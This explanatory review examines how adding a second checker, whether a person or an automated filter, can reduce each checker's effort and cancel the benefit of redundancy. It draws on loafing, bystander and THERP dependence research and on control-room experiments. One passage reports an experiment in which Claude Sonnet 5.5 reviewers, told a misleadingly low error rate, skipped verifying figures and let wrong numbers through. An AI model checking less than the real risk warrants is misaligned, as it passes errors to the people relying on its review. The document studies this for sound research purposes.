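# Reduced effort by human checkers when a second person or an automated check is also present

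## What a second check adds, and how much lost effort cancels it

In safety work, redundancy means having more than one checker cover the same items, so that one can catch what another misses. In hospitals, one nurse works out a drug dose from the prescription and draws it into a syringe, and a second nurse works out the dose again before the injection. If the first nurse misplaced a decimal point, the second may notice. Airlines have two pilots monitor the autopilot for the same reason, and in breast screening two radiologists often read the same X-rays.

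People who use AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on a computer with some independence, can be in a similar arrangement. An automated safety filter reviews the actions the agent proposes and blocks, allows or escalates them, and the user also approves or refuses some actions.

Adding a checker can catch errors that others miss, but it may also lead the existing checkers to put in less effort. A nurse who knows that a colleague will repeat the calculation may take a little less care over it. Psychologists use the term social loafing for putting less effort into a task when working with others than when working alone. Simple arithmetic shows how large this loss of effort would have to be to cancel the benefit of the second check.

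### Kinds of check, and two things to measure

Redundant checks can be parallel or sequential. Two pilots who watch one autopilot at the same time provide parallel redundancy. The two nurses provide sequential redundancy, because one inspects an item after the other has. Sequential checks also differ in what the second checker knows. In a blinded check, the second nurse calculates from the prescription without seeing the first nurse's figure. In a nonblinded check, the second nurse sees the figure and confirms or disputes it. Airport screening is nonblinded when one screener flags a bag and hands it to a colleague for a closer look.

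Researchers can measure effort or outcome. Measures of effort include the time a checker spends on a document, the area of an X-ray searched, and the number of cross-checks, in which the checker looks at the underlying data to verify what an automated system reports. The main measure of outcome is the detection rate, the share of real errors that a checker, or a set of checkers together, catches.

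Measuring only checking effort or only detected failures can mislead. In *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation*, by Cymek, Jahn and Manzey, students supervised a simulated chemical plant whose automation never failed in 144 trials. Because there were no failures to catch, the experimenters counted how often each student opened the two readings needed to verify the automation, which measured effort but not detection. *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (Cymek, 2024) describes two aviation studies in which pairs detected no more autopilot failures than people working alone. The researchers in those studies suspected that the pairs had cross-checked less, but they had not measured cross-checking, and partners who worked hard but overlooked the same failures would have produced the same result.

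### The gain from independent checks

Suppose a checker catches 70 of every 100 errors. A second, equally good checker goes over the same items and catches 70% of the remaining 30, or 21 errors, leaving nine. A third catches 6.3 of those nine on average, leaving 2.7. The joint detection rate rises from 70% to 91% and then to 97.3%, the figures Cymek uses to illustrate the principle.

In general, if each checker has detection rate *p*, each misses a share 1 − *p*. Two independent checkers both miss an error with probability (1 − *p*)², so together they catch

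1 − (1 − *p*)²

of the errors, and *n* checkers catch 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The increments shrink quickly. In the example the second checker adds 21 percentage points and the third adds a little over six.

Independence is a strong assumption here. It means that the second checker does as well on the errors the first one missed as on errors in general. If the missed errors are harder to catch, the second checker will catch fewer than 70% of them, even at full effort.

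False alarms accumulate by the same formula. If an alarm from either checker is enough to stop an item, two independent checkers who each wrongly flag 10% of sound items will together flag 19%. This is a drawback in mammography, where, as Cymek notes, some studies of double reading found that the extra false alarms outweighed the extra cancers detected. The rest of the arithmetic covers only detection, so it slightly overstates the benefit of the second check.

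### The break-even point

Now let both checkers slacken. Call the reduced detection rate of each one *q*. The pair does no better than one careful checker when

1 − (1 − *q*)² = *p*, which gives *q* = 1 − √(1 − *p*).

If a careful checker catches 70% of errors, the break-even rate *q* is about 45%, because the square root of 0.3 is about 0.55. Two checkers who each catch 45% of the errors together catch about as many as that one careful checker. The second check still helps if each person catches more than 45%, but below that the organisation would do better with one careful checker.

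| Detection rate of one careful checker | Rate at which two slack checkers only match it | Relative loss each can afford | Misses per 100 errors, careful alone → each slack checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 29% | 41% | 50 → 71 |
| 70% | 45% | 35% | 30 → 55 |
| 90% | 68% | 24% | 10 → 32 |
| 99% | 90% | 9% | 1 → 10 |

The better the checkers are, the smaller the relative loss of effort that cancels the benefit of a second check. A second check helps only with errors the first one misses. If the first checker catches half the errors, a second can add a lot, and both can reduce their effort considerably before that benefit is gone. If the first catches 99%, a second can add at most one percentage point, and a modest drop in effort by both cancels it.

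The algebra gives the same answer. If *m* is the careful checker's miss rate, 1 − *p*, the ratio of the break-even rate to the careful rate is 1/(1 + √*m*). When *m* is near 1, the ratio is near one half, so each of two very poor checkers could lose almost half of an already tiny detection rate. As *m* approaches zero, the ratio approaches 1 and the tolerable loss disappears. The last column of the table counts misses instead, and it shows that the 99% checker can make ten times as many before the pair falls to the level of one careful person. Both descriptions are correct. Which one applies to a real workplace depends on whether slackening removes a share of the detection rate or multiplies the misses, and the formula doesn't determine which.

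Both checkers need not slacken equally. If the first keeps to 70% and the second drops to 10%, the pair still catches 73%. It cannot catch less than the first checker does, provided the second does not overrule correct findings. The pair falls below the careful individual only if the first checker slackens too. With the first at 60% and the second at 20%, for instance, the errors that both miss come to 0.4 × 0.8 = 32%, and the pair catches 68%. The most damaging case is therefore one in which each person relies on the other. (A filter and a user of unequal strength obey the same rule.)

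### Failing together at full effort

The gain from a second check can also be lost when both checkers try as hard as ever. If a prescriber writes a 3 that looks like an 8, two nurses may both read it as an 8, calculate correctly from it, and arrive at the same wrong dose. Their errors are correlated because they share a cause.

The classic treatment of this problem is Swain and Guttmann's (1980) *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications*, which sets out the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP), a method for estimating how often people err. In one of its examples, an operator must reopen two neighbouring valves after maintenance, and the system works if either is open. The chance of forgetting one valve is 1 in 100. An operator who forgets the first will surely forget its neighbour, so the chance that both stay shut is also 1 in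 100. Treating the two errors as independent would give 1 in 10,000, which is a hundred times too low.

If person A does a task and person B checks it with equal accuracy, full independence would make the chance of an uncaught error the square of A's error rate. Swain and Guttmann call such independence "most unusual". They also think complete dependence, in which B misses everything that A got wrong, is unlikely. They define three levels between these extremes and give a formula for each of the five levels. Each formula gives the probability that the second person fails, given that the first has failed, where *k* is the second person's failure rate under independence. *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data* (Yang and Park, 2026) prints the same five formulas from the handbook's 1983 edition.

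The table gives them for two checkers who each miss 30% of errors. The last column repeats the break-even calculation at each level, assuming the level stays the same when effort falls.

| Dependence | Formula | Second checker misses, when the first has missed | Pair catches | Break-even rate for each checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | *k* | 30% | 91% | 45% |
| Low | (1 + 19*k*)/20 | 33.5% | 90% | 46% |
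| Moderate | (1 + 6*k*)/7 | 40% | 88% | 49% |
| High | (1 + *k*)/2 | 65% | 80.5% | 58% |
| Complete | 1 | 100% | 70% | 70% |

Yang and Park rewrite all five formulas as one, *a* + (1 − *a*)*k*, where *a* is the degree of dependence: 0 for zero dependence, 1/20 for low, 1/7 for moderate, 1/2 for high and 1 for complete. For two equally good checkers, the gain from the second is (1 − *a*) × *p* × (1 − *p*), so *a* is the fraction of the gain lost to dependence. In the example, the second checker adds 21 percentage points if independent and half that under high dependence.

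Low and moderate dependence matter little when each checker misses 30% of errors, but much more when checkers are good. If each misses 1%, one error in 10,000 gets past both when their misses are independent, and about six do when dependence is low. Most of that difference comes from the 5% of cases in which the second checker fails for the same reason as the first. Swain and Guttmann therefore advise analysts to distrust any very low joint failure rate for a person and a checker, and to recheck the dependence they assumed.

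According to Swain and Guttmann's handbook, two checks become more dependent as the tasks get closer in time and space, and as the people involved become more alike in status, training and responsibility. Two nurses of the same grade who check a syringe side by side, within the same minute, are close on all of these measures. Swain and Guttmann give the example of a person checking his own income tax return. If he adds the same column of figures again straight away in the same order, they expect high dependence. If he adds it from the bottom upwards, they expect low dependence, though he can still misread a badly written digit both times. If he waits a day, a fresh calculation is practically independent of the first, but he will probably misread an ambiguous instruction the same way again. A second check can therefore be excellent at catching slips of arithmetic and still be nearly useless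 against a misunderstanding shared by both checks.

The formulas have a weak foundation. Swain and Guttmann's chapter deals mainly with successive tasks by one person, so applying it to two inspectors is an extension, though their own example of A and B suggests it. They also ignored negative dependence, in which one failure makes the next less likely, as when rivals try to catch each other's mistakes, because they considered it rare in the cooperative atmosphere of a power plant. They set the fractions by judgement, as interim values that gave believable answers, and rejected a more even spacing because it made the jump from zero to low dependence too large.

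More than four decades later, analysts still use those values unchanged, according to Yang and Park, who have begun to estimate the degree of dependence from data. Using errors made by student operators running a start-up procedure on a simplified nuclear simulator, they estimated degrees between about 20% and 100% for eight pairs of actions. Those estimates would put every pair above THERP's moderate level. But each rests on only one or two runs, out of 12 to 16, in which both actions failed, and the same operator performed both actions, with no second person checking. The estimates give reason to doubt the low settings, but they don't show which level applies to two nurses. The US nuclear regulator, the NRC, has issued guidance that takes a different approach. The analyst first asks whether two errors are independent or completely dependent, and for cases in between estimates how the first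 error changes the circumstances of the second.

### Sagan's argument that more people can mean less reliability

In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, the political scientist Scott Sagan (2004) argued that putting more security forces at nuclear sites may make them less secure. He was responding to experts who urged the US Congress to add guards and patrols at nuclear facilities after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Sagan gave three ways this could backfire. The first is a common-mode error, a single fault that defeats all the supposedly separate safeguards at once. The second is what he called social shirking, where guards do less because others are on duty. The third is overcompensation, where people who feel better protected take bigger risks.

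As Cymek and colleagues summarise the calculation, Sagan supposed that each added person lowers every individual's reliability by about 15% through social loafing. Under that assumption, crews of two or three are still more reliable than one operator, but reliability declines in larger crews and eventually falls below that of a single operator.

Suppose a guard is 95% reliable alone, and each added colleague lowers everyone's reliability by 15 percentage points. Two guards at 80% each reach 96% together, and three at 65% reach 95.7%. Four at 50% reach only 93.8%, less than the lone guard. This reversal matches the pattern in Sagan's calculation. The result for the pair also agrees with the break-even formula, under which each guard could fall to 78% before the second added nothing.

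However, small changes in the assumption move the turning point a long way. If each newcomer instead cuts individual reliability to 85% of its previous value, the same guards do better than one person until the crew reaches eight. If the 15% loss happens only once, when a guard stops working alone, adding guards never lowers overall reliability, and four guards at 81% would miss about one threat in 700. The argument thus depends on the loss growing with each added guard. Sagan assumed the 15%, and his calculation shows that adding people can lower reliability under plausible-looking conditions, but not that it does so at any actual plant.

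A later simulation attributes some of the harm to shared failures rather than shirking. Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, modelled a generic security system, added guards to it and found support for two of Sagan's three mechanisms. Common-mode errors made the system backfire, while shirking made it inefficient and worsened the effect of the common-mode errors. Because a simulation only works out the consequences of its designer's assumptions, this is not independent evidence about guards. But the figures for two checkers show the same interaction. Suppose each checker would catch 70% of errors alone but loses 15% of that rate when paired, leaving 59.5%. If their misses are independent, the pair still catches 84% of errors. Under high dependence, the pair catches 71.5%, barely more than the 70% that one careful person would catch.

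## Why people check less when another check exists

Sagan assumed his 15% loss of reliability, but psychologists have measured such losses in other tasks for decades. They have offered several explanations, which lead to different predictions about when a checker will slacken and what would prevent it. If nurses take less care because nobody can tell whose mistake got through, recording each nurse's result separately should help. It would help less if they take less care because a good colleague actually makes their own care less valuable.

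### Social loafing

The oldest measurements come from Max Ringelmann, who asked workers to pull on a rope as hard as they could. One man pulled with a force of about 63 kg on average, and eight men together pulled with 248 kg, less than four times as much. The men may have tried less hard in a group. They may also have pulled at slightly different moments or in different directions.

Latané, Williams and Harkins (1979), in *Many Hands Make Light the Work*, ran two experiments to separate reduced effort from poor coordination. In the first, eight groups of six male students clapped and cheered as loudly as they could for five seconds at a time. On average, each person produced 71% as much sound pressure in a pair as alone, 51% in a group of four, and 40% in a group of six. These figures reflect both causes, because sound waves from several people partly cancel one another.

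In the second experiment the students wore blindfolds, and headphones played them a recording of six people shouting, so they could hear neither themselves nor each other. On some trials a student shouted alone but believed that one or five others were shouting with him. Poor coordination could not affect those trials, so any drop must come from reduced effort. Students shouted at 82% of their solo intensity when they believed they had one partner and at 74% when they believed they had five. Real groups of two and six reached 66% and 36%. Latané and colleagues concluded that reduced effort and poor coordination each accounted for about half of the loss.

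Ingham and colleagues had earlier misled blindfolded rope pullers in a similar way. Participants pulled at 90% of their solo strength when they believed they had one partner and at 85% when they believed they had two to six.

In both studies, most of the loss in effort came when the first partner was added. The shouters' effort fell by 18 percentage points when they imagined one companion, and by only eight more when they imagined five. This favours the milder version of Sagan's calculation, in which the loss happens mostly once, over the version in which everyone loses a further 15% with each new guard. However, shouting for five seconds is very different from guarding a nuclear site, so the same pattern may not hold there.

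Latané and colleagues offered three explanations for why people try less hard in groups. People may suspect their partners of slacking and hold back to keep things fair. They may aim for a result that is merely good enough, which a group reaches more easily than one person does. Or they may see little benefit in trying hard, because the experimenter measures only the group's output. If *n* people share the credit equally, each gets only 1/*n* of the credit for their own contribution. Students whose effort followed that incentive exactly would have shouted at 50% of their solo level in pairs and 17% in groups of six. They shouted much louder than that, so the weaker incentive was at most part of what determined their effort.

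Latané and colleagues thought the "good enough" explanation unlikely, because the experimenters kept asking for as much noise as possible. It is more plausible for checking, because an error needs catching only once, whereas noise from several people adds up. A checker with a partner can reasonably believe that the job will get done with less effort from him.

### Good partners, bad partners

Karau and Williams (1993), in *Social Loafing*, combined 78 studies and found that people put in less effort in groups than alone, by an average of 0.44 standard deviations. The average person working in a group tried harder than only about a third of people working alone. People loafed less, or not at all, when someone could evaluate their individual contribution, when the task meant something to them, when they expected their co-workers to do badly, or when their contribution was unique.

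Karau and Williams explained this pattern with what they called the collective effort model. A person works hard in a group to the extent that three things hold together:

- effort improves the person's own performance;
- that performance changes the group's result, and the result changes what the person gets;
- the person values what he or she gets.

The terms multiply, so if one of them is close to zero, effort should collapse however strong the others are.

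A second check weakens the link between one checker's effort and the outcome. A nurse's care in calculating a dose affects the patient only if her colleague would have missed the mistake she avoided. The better the colleague, the less often that happens. The model therefore predicts that checkers will slacken more beside a reliable partner than beside a poor one, and less when a supervisor can see each person's findings or when they care a great deal about the outcome. Redundant checks also leave little room for a unique contribution, because they duplicate work by design. Cymek points out that difficulty may offset this, because people doing a hard task feel that their partner could miss things and that their own contribution is still needed.

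The same reasoning can predict extra effort through social compensation, in which people work harder in a team because they expect a partner to do badly. Williams and Karau (1991), in *Social Loafing and Social Compensation*, asked participants to think of uses for everyday objects and either pooled their ideas with a partner's or counted them separately. Participants who expected a poor partner and regarded the task as meaningful produced more ideas when these were pooled. So a radiologist who has seen a colleague miss obvious tumours may search more carefully than she would alone.

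Working with someone else can also raise effort. Cymek notes that people often do simple, well-practised tasks better when somebody else is present, and that group members may compete when others can recognise their individual results. Experiments therefore measure the fall in effort after these influences have partly offset it. This is one reason to expect different results from a pair of anonymous students and a pair of pilots who know each other.

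### Diffusion of responsibility

Loafing affects how hard someone works at a shared task, while diffusion of responsibility affects whether someone acts at all. A person feels less obliged to step in because others could do so. Research on this effect began after newspapers reported in 1964 that 38 neighbours had watched the murder of Kitty Genovese in New York without calling the police, an account that later researchers have disputed.

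Darley and Latané (1968), in *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*, tested the idea with students who sat in separate rooms and talked over an intercom, where all the other voices were recordings. In one recording, a speaker mentioned being prone to seizures and later became incoherent, begged for help and choked. Only one microphone worked at a time, so participants could not find out what the other listeners were doing. The experimenters varied how many other people each participant believed were listening and timed how long she took to leave her room and report the seizure.

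| People believed to hear the seizure | Participants | Reported it before the voice was cut off | Average response time | Chance that at least one reports it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13 | 85% | 52 s | 85% |
| 2 | 26 | 62% | 93 s | 86% |
| 5 | 13 | 31% | 166 s | 84% |

The last column applies the formula for independent checkers, 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, to the middle column. The victim's chance of help was about the same with one listener, two or five, because each person's willingness to act fell by almost exactly enough to cancel the benefit of extra listeners. The match is this close partly by luck, since one participant in a group of 13 changes the result by eight percentage points. Darley and Latané made a similar calculation over time and found that five listeners were worse early on. After 45 seconds, a lone listener had helped in about half of cases, and the hypothetical groups of five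 had not helped at all. After the first minute, the victim was likely to get help from at least one person, however many were listening.

Darley and Latané described three ways in which the presence of others might hold a person back. The duty to act is shared, the blame for failing to act is shared, and someone else may already have dealt with the problem unseen. All three can apply to a checker who works out of sight of the other one, and none requires the partner to be skilled. In their experiment, participants heard what seemed to be another person having a seizure. Some believed that the other listener was a premedical student, an undergraduate preparing for medical school, who occasionally worked in a hospital's emergency wards. All five of them reported the seizure, in 60 seconds on average, which was if anything faster than participants with an ordinary companion. Under the collective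 effort model, one would expect people to rely more on someone better qualified, but five participants are too few to settle the matter.

The participants knew that other people were listening, but they said this had made no difference to what they did. Asking checkers may therefore not reveal whether they check less when someone else is also checking.

The finding that people help less when others are present has held up. FORRT's *Bystander Effect*, a teaching chapter, describes a 1981 review by Latané and Nida in which people helped more often when alone in 48 of 56 comparisons. About 75% of people helped when alone, against less than 53% in groups. *The Bystander-Effect* (Fischer, Krueger and colleagues, 2011) later combined 105 effect sizes from more than 7,700 participants and found that the presence of others reduced helping by an average of 0.35 standard deviations.

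Having company reduced helping less in dangerous emergencies. The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, reported an earlier experiment by Fischer's group in which participants saw a man turn violent towards a woman. When the man was small and skinny, 50% of participants who were alone went to help, compared with 6% of those with company. When he was large and brutal, the figures were 44% and 40%. Fischer and colleagues' explanation is that people recognise more quickly and clearly that a dangerous emergency is real.

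If this carries over to checking, a second checker should do little harm when a fault is obvious, since anyone who sees it will stop the work. Harm is more likely when someone has only a faint doubt, such as about a dose that looks slightly high. The analogy is imperfect, though, because a bystander already knows that something may be wrong and only has to decide whether to act, while a checker usually has to search for a problem first and may never learn that a decision was needed.

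### What a self-interested checker would do

A checker might also rationally decide to put in less effort. The following derivation is hypothetical and does not describe any real group of checkers.

Suppose an item is faulty with probability π, and a fault that escapes costs *L*. Another layer, either a colleague or a filter, catches a share *r* of the faults. The checker spends effort *e*, at a cost of *c* per unit, and misses a fault with probability exp(−*ke*), where *k* measures how productive the effort is. Every extra unit of effort then removes the same fraction of the remaining misses. The checker's expected cost is

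*ce* + π*L*(1 − *r*) exp(−*ke*).

One more unit of effort costs *c* and saves *k*π*L*(1 − *r*) exp(−*ke*). The checker does best to stop where the two are equal, which gives a miss rate of

exp(−*ke*) = *c* / (*k*π*L*(1 − *r*)).

A fault gets past both layers only if the other layer misses it, with probability 1 − *r*, and the checker misses it too. Multiplying the two probabilities cancels the (1 − *r*), so

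joint miss rate = *c* / (*k*π*L*).

The formula no longer includes the quality of the other layer, because when the filter is better, the checker reduces their effort just enough that the same share of faults escapes. The table sets *c*/(*k*π*L*) at 5%.

| Share caught by the other layer (*r*) | Checker's own miss rate | Checker's effort, relative to working alone | Joint miss rate | Joint miss rate if the checker kept working as if alone |
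|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 100% | 5% | 5% |
| 0.5 | 10% | 77% | 5% | 2.5% |
| 0.9 | 50% | 23% | 5% | 0.5% |
| 0.95 | 100% | 0% | 5% | 0.25% |

Until *r* reaches 0.95, a better layer saves the checker time but does not reduce the number of escaped faults, because the checker offsets the improvement by checking less. At 0.95 the checker stops checking, so further improvements do reduce escapes. A layer that catches 99% of faults, for example, lets 1% through. Counting both effort and escaped faults, the checker's expected loss falls by about three quarters from the top row to the bottom one.

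The other layer may also be a person who makes the same calculation. Under the exponential law, miss rates multiply when efforts add, so the joint miss rate depends only on total effort. If each checker bears all of *L* when a fault escapes, the two together put in as much effort as one would alone, however they divide it. If they divide it evenly, each misses 22% of faults and the pair misses 5%. If they also share the blame, so that each bears only half of *L*, the joint miss rate doubles to 10%, and the pair does worse than one person who bears all of *L*.

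Under the exponential law, two checkers who each halve their effort catch as many errors as one careful checker, and this holds for every row of the earlier break-even table. In the loafing experiments, shouters with one imagined partner reduced their effort by only 18%, and rope pullers by only 10%. If two checkers who could each catch 70% of errors alone at full effort both reduced their effort by 18%, together they would catch 86%, compared with 91% at full effort. Loafing on this scale is therefore much too small to cancel the benefit of a second check, provided that checking resembles shouting and the exponential law is roughly right. The purely self-interested checker reduces his effort far more than the students in these experiments did.

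Four assumptions do most of the work in the derivation.

The basic model assumes that a checker can find any fault with enough effort. *Queue & AI* (Bartolucci and Vivo, 2026) analyses a similar problem, human review of AI drafts, and adds a floor to the miss rate because some errors remain however long the reviewer looks. With a floor of 10%, the joint miss rate in the example falls from 15% when the checker works alone to 10% at *r* = 0.5 and 6% at *r* = 0.9. A second layer then improves safety even though the checker makes less effort, because it catches some faults that the checker would miss with any amount of effort.

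**The faults that get past the other layer are no harder than the rest.** Suppose instead that half of all faults are hard, so that effort is only half as productive against them, and that the filter catches exactly the easy half. A checker who doesn't know this misses about 14% of all faults when he works alone. With the filter, he cuts his effort to the 77% in the table, and about 16% get through. The result is slightly worse even though his reasoning was sound given what he believed.

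The case for checking less when another check exists depends on the checker knowing how good that check is. Suppose he believes it catches 90% of faults, and so checks loosely enough to miss half of those that reach him. If it really catches only 50%, a quarter of all faults escape.

The formula assumes that the checker and the organisation place the same value on *L*. However, organisations often add a check because they want fewer escapes than they have now, which means they value *L* more highly than the checker does. The checker can then have a rational reason to reduce effort, even though doing so defeats the purpose of the second check.

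Checking less is therefore sensible when someone has measured how often the other layer catches the same kind of fault, the two layers fail for different reasons, the checker bears all the consequences of a miss, and the saved time goes to something worthwhile. Bartolucci and Vivo show that a growing queue can also justify it. When other tasks are waiting, each minute of review delays more work, so a reviewer who wants to minimise total delay should check fewer drafts and spend less time on each. They derive this mathematically and do not test it on reviewers.

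### A related model, tested on AI reviewers

*Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) derives nearly the same formula while asking how much time AI assistance really saves. In its model, a worker checks a draft written by an AI system, and the longer he looks, the more likely he is to find an error, with the same diminishing returns as above. If he knows the system's error rate and checks optimally, he lets errors through at the same rate whatever the system's quality, until the system is so good that checking is no longer worth the time. In the terms used here, a better drafting system has the same effect as a larger *r*, because either way fewer faults reach the person.

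Lijo works through an example in which finding an error takes five minutes on average, repairing it takes ten, and an escaped error leads to a loss of 600 minutes. A worker should then stop checking once fewer than about 0.85% of drafts are faulty. A worker who believes errors are ten times rarer than they are spends about 12 fewer minutes on each draft but loses a net 33.5 minutes once the extra escaped errors are counted. One who believes errors are ten times more common than they are loses about seven minutes. Lijo notes that the constant escape rate depends on the exponential law and on the worker reading the whole draft, but that workers who believe errors are rarer check less whatever the shape of the detection curve.

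In one experiment with AI reviewers and no people, Claude Sonnet 5.5 reviewed short financial briefs containing nine figures and could look up each figure in the companies' official filings. The instructions counted each lookup as three minutes of work and each missed error as ten hours, so checking every figure was worthwhile only if more than 4.5% of drafts were faulty. In one test, 30% of the drafts contained a wrong figure. When the instructions gave the true rate, every reviewer looked something up and no errors were missed. When the instructions gave a rate of 3%, 29 of 40 reviewers looked up nothing, and a wrong figure remained in 22.5% of the briefs. Telling reviewers to treat the stated rate as unverified barely changed this, as 26 of 40 described the 3% figure as unverified and then checked nothing.

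Every error that escaped was in a figure nobody had looked up, so errors got through because of reduced effort, not a lower standard of judgement. This supports the prediction about misplaced trust, at least for one model that had the costs written into its instructions. It does not test whether the escape rate stays constant, because nine lookups were enough to find every error and reviewers rarely chose a number between zero and nine. In the tests with true rates, reviewers looked up either none or all nine of the figures in 96% of reviews, whereas the theory predicts a gradual increase. The result also doesn't show what people would do, since few work from a written price list.

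### Causes that need no partner

Checkers can slacken even when nobody else is involved. Without a suitable control group of people working alone, researchers would mistake this for social loafing.

**Declining vigilance** is the loss of attention over a long watch. Mackworth (1948), in *The Breakdown of Vigilance During Prolonged Visual Search*, had observers watch a pointer move round a blank clock face for two hours and report its rare double jumps. They missed about 16% of the jumps in the first half hour and about 26% in the second. Two pilots who both miss an autopilot failure at the end of a long flight may have relied on each other, or each may have lost attention after watching for so long.

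To tell a loss of vigilance from loafing, an experimenter needs a comparison group of people who work alone for the same length of time. If effort declines equally steeply in both groups, the cause is a loss of vigilance, while a gap between the groups from the start points to loafing. Cymek's inspection experiments allow this comparison. About 20 people inspected alone and 40 in pairs, and she compared their effort and results from one block of trials to the next. A gap that opens gradually is harder to interpret, because partners may be learning how far they can rely on each other.

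**The low-prevalence effect** is the tendency to miss targets more often when they are rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, asked observers to find tools among other objects in images that resembled baggage scans. Observers missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Targets are often similarly rare in real inspections. Cymek puts the rate in breast screening at three to five cancers per thousand examinations.

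The formula for the self-interested checker also predicts more misses when targets are rarer, since the optimal miss rate rises as π falls. But it overstates the effect. It predicts that a fiftyfold drop in prevalence will multiply misses by fifty, whereas in the experiment they roughly quadrupled. People may also miss rare targets for reasons unrelated to saving time, for example because they come to expect a "no" and demand stronger evidence before they say "yes".

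The effect of low prevalence is especially easy to confuse with loafing when the checks are sequential. If 2% of items are faulty and a first layer removes 90% of the faulty ones, the next checker sees faults in about 0.2% of items. That checker may miss a larger share of them even if he tries just as hard and doesn't know that a first layer exists. The right comparison is with someone who works alone on the same filtered items, because a comparison with someone who inspects the original items would count the low-prevalence effect as loafing.

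**Learned trust** comes from experience with the thing being inspected. A person who supervises a machine that has worked perfectly for months will check it less, with or without a colleague. This is complacency if the person checks less than the machine's error rate warrants. Experimenters can separate complacency from loafing by having individuals and pairs supervise the same machine, with the same record of failures. Trust in the machine should affect both groups alike, so only the extra drop in checking among the pairs is loafing. Experiments on a simulated chemical plant have compared individuals and pairs this way, and in some of them the people in pairs did cross-check less. Trust in the partner differs from trust in the machine because both loafing theory and the self-interested calculation predict that it will reduce effort. Experimenters can study it by varying the partner's accuracy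 while keeping the machine the same.

**Habituation** is a weakening response to a repeated signal. Someone who has clicked through the same warning two hundred times may stop reading it, even if he doesn't especially trust the system that produces it. A code reviewer who approves a long run of similar-looking changes could also habituate. An experimenter can test for this by changing how the warning looks while keeping its accuracy and the number of people checking the same. If attention recovers, repetition caused the decline. A person who was loafing would have no reason to look more closely at a warning just because its colour changed.

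## Two people checking the same automated system at the same time

Around 2000, American researchers had individuals and pairs supervise the same automation in a simulated cockpit. This comparison can separate loafing from learned trust, but the researchers counted only people's errors. From 2007, psychologists in Berlin used a simulated control room in which every check took mouse clicks, so they could also measure how much each person checked.

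### Crews in a simulated cockpit

People using automated aids can make two kinds of mistake. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the aid did not flag it. In a commission error, a person follows the aid's instruction even though other instruments contradict it. Skitka and colleagues (2000), in *Automation bias and errors*, found that two-person crews were as likely as people working alone to make either kind.

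Skitka's final report to NASA, *Automation*, appears to describe the same experiment in detail. Of the 144 students, 96 worked in crews of two and 48 worked alone. A pilot used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target, pressed a button when the aircraft passed a marked point on a map, and pressed other buttons when a gauge went into the red. The automated aid announced most of these events and recommended a response. Over four flights it failed to announce six events and gave six wrong instructions. The students knew that the aid could be wrong and that the map and gauges were always right. In crews of two, the pilot steered and pressed all the buttons. The co-pilot helped watch the screen and worked through 75 multiplication problems, which stood in for a co-pilot's other duties.

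Crews of all sizes averaged 1.85 omission errors and 3.25 commission errors, out of a possible six of each. Having a second person made no significant difference to either. If people working alone err at those rates, a partner who watched just as carefully and erred independently would cut the averages to about 0.6 and 1.8. The experiment was probably large enough to detect gains of that size. It did detect a gain of 1.25 commission errors from training, as students whose training explained both kinds of error averaged 2.59, against 3.84 after ordinary training. It could easily have missed a gain half as large.

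Loafing may explain why the second person added so little. Skitka cites an experiment by Harkins and Szymanski (1989) in which people in groups of three made more than twice as many errors at spotting brief flashes on a screen as they did alone. But the multiplication problems also kept the co-pilot busy, and a co-pilot who noticed something still had to get the pilot to press the button. Both people also read the same announcements from the same aid, so one wrong instruction could mislead them both even if both were trying hard. Skitka did not measure how often each person looked at the gauges, so the results fit all these explanations.

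Cymek and colleagues cite a second aviation study, by Mosier, Skitka, Dunbar and McDonnell (2001), as also finding no obvious benefit from teams. It seems to be the companion experiment with pilots at NASA's Ames centre that Skitka mentions, which she says included only two-person crews. If so, it shows that trained crews still make omission and commission errors, but it cannot show whether they make fewer than pilots working alone.

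### The Berlin control room

The Berlin task is modelled on the work of a chemical plant operator and combines three jobs on one screen. In the first, the participant compares the actual and required amounts of a chemical, works out the difference and types in an order within ten seconds. In another, the participant opens and closes valves in a set sequence to drain used coolant from two vessels and refill them. One round takes at least 14 to 38 seconds, and the speed varies so that the work never becomes fully routine.

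The remaining job is to supervise an automated system that controls a series of reaction chambers. For each chamber, the screen shows the system's diagnosis, such as "temperature high", and the action it is about to take. The participant can let this pass or check it by clicking to open the raw readings. Every diagnosis depends on two readings, so a full check takes two clicks. A chamber disappears after five seconds if the participant does nothing, and each click adds three seconds. A participant who finds that the readings contradict the diagnosis switches that chamber to manual control.

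Because the other two jobs compete for the same minutes, skipping a check has an immediate benefit, as it often does at work.

The 2016 experiment simulated its joint condition. The experimenters introduced two participants to each other as teammates, seated them at neighbouring workstations with a movable wall in between, and asked them not to talk. Before the practice run, each had to wait for the other to enter a workstation's network address, as if the two computers were being linked. Each person then worked through the whole task separately, and the researchers combined the two records afterwards. The experimenters explained the deception at the end of the session.

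According to the instructions, each partner would handle the chemicals and the coolant alone, but the two would share responsibility for the automation. Only the team's performance would count. If one partner caught an error, the other would get no alert, but the trial would count as correct for both.

These instructions favour loafing because nobody would evaluate either person separately and one person's check was enough for both. Because the link was fake, a partner's actual behaviour could not influence anyone, so any difference in checking had to come from the belief that a partner existed. Latané and colleagues used imagined companions in their shouting experiment for the same reason. Real colleagues can talk, notice each other slacking, or see that the other has already opened a reading and leave it to them. The Berlin experiments excluded these interactions, which isolated the effect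 of believing in a partner but made the setting less realistic.

### The first two Berlin studies

Domeinski, Wagner, Schoebel and Manzey (2007) began the series with a study of loafing and social compensation, and Manzey, Boehme and Schoebel (2013) continued it. Cymek and colleagues report that in both studies, participants who believed they shared the monitoring cross-checked significantly less than participants working alone and were more likely to miss an automation failure.

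These results showed that individuals made less effort when they had a partner, but not that the second person was useless, because neither study compared pairs' combined performance with that of people working alone. That comparison would have been hard to make because the people working alone performed so close to the maximum that a partner could add little.

### What 36 participants did in 2016

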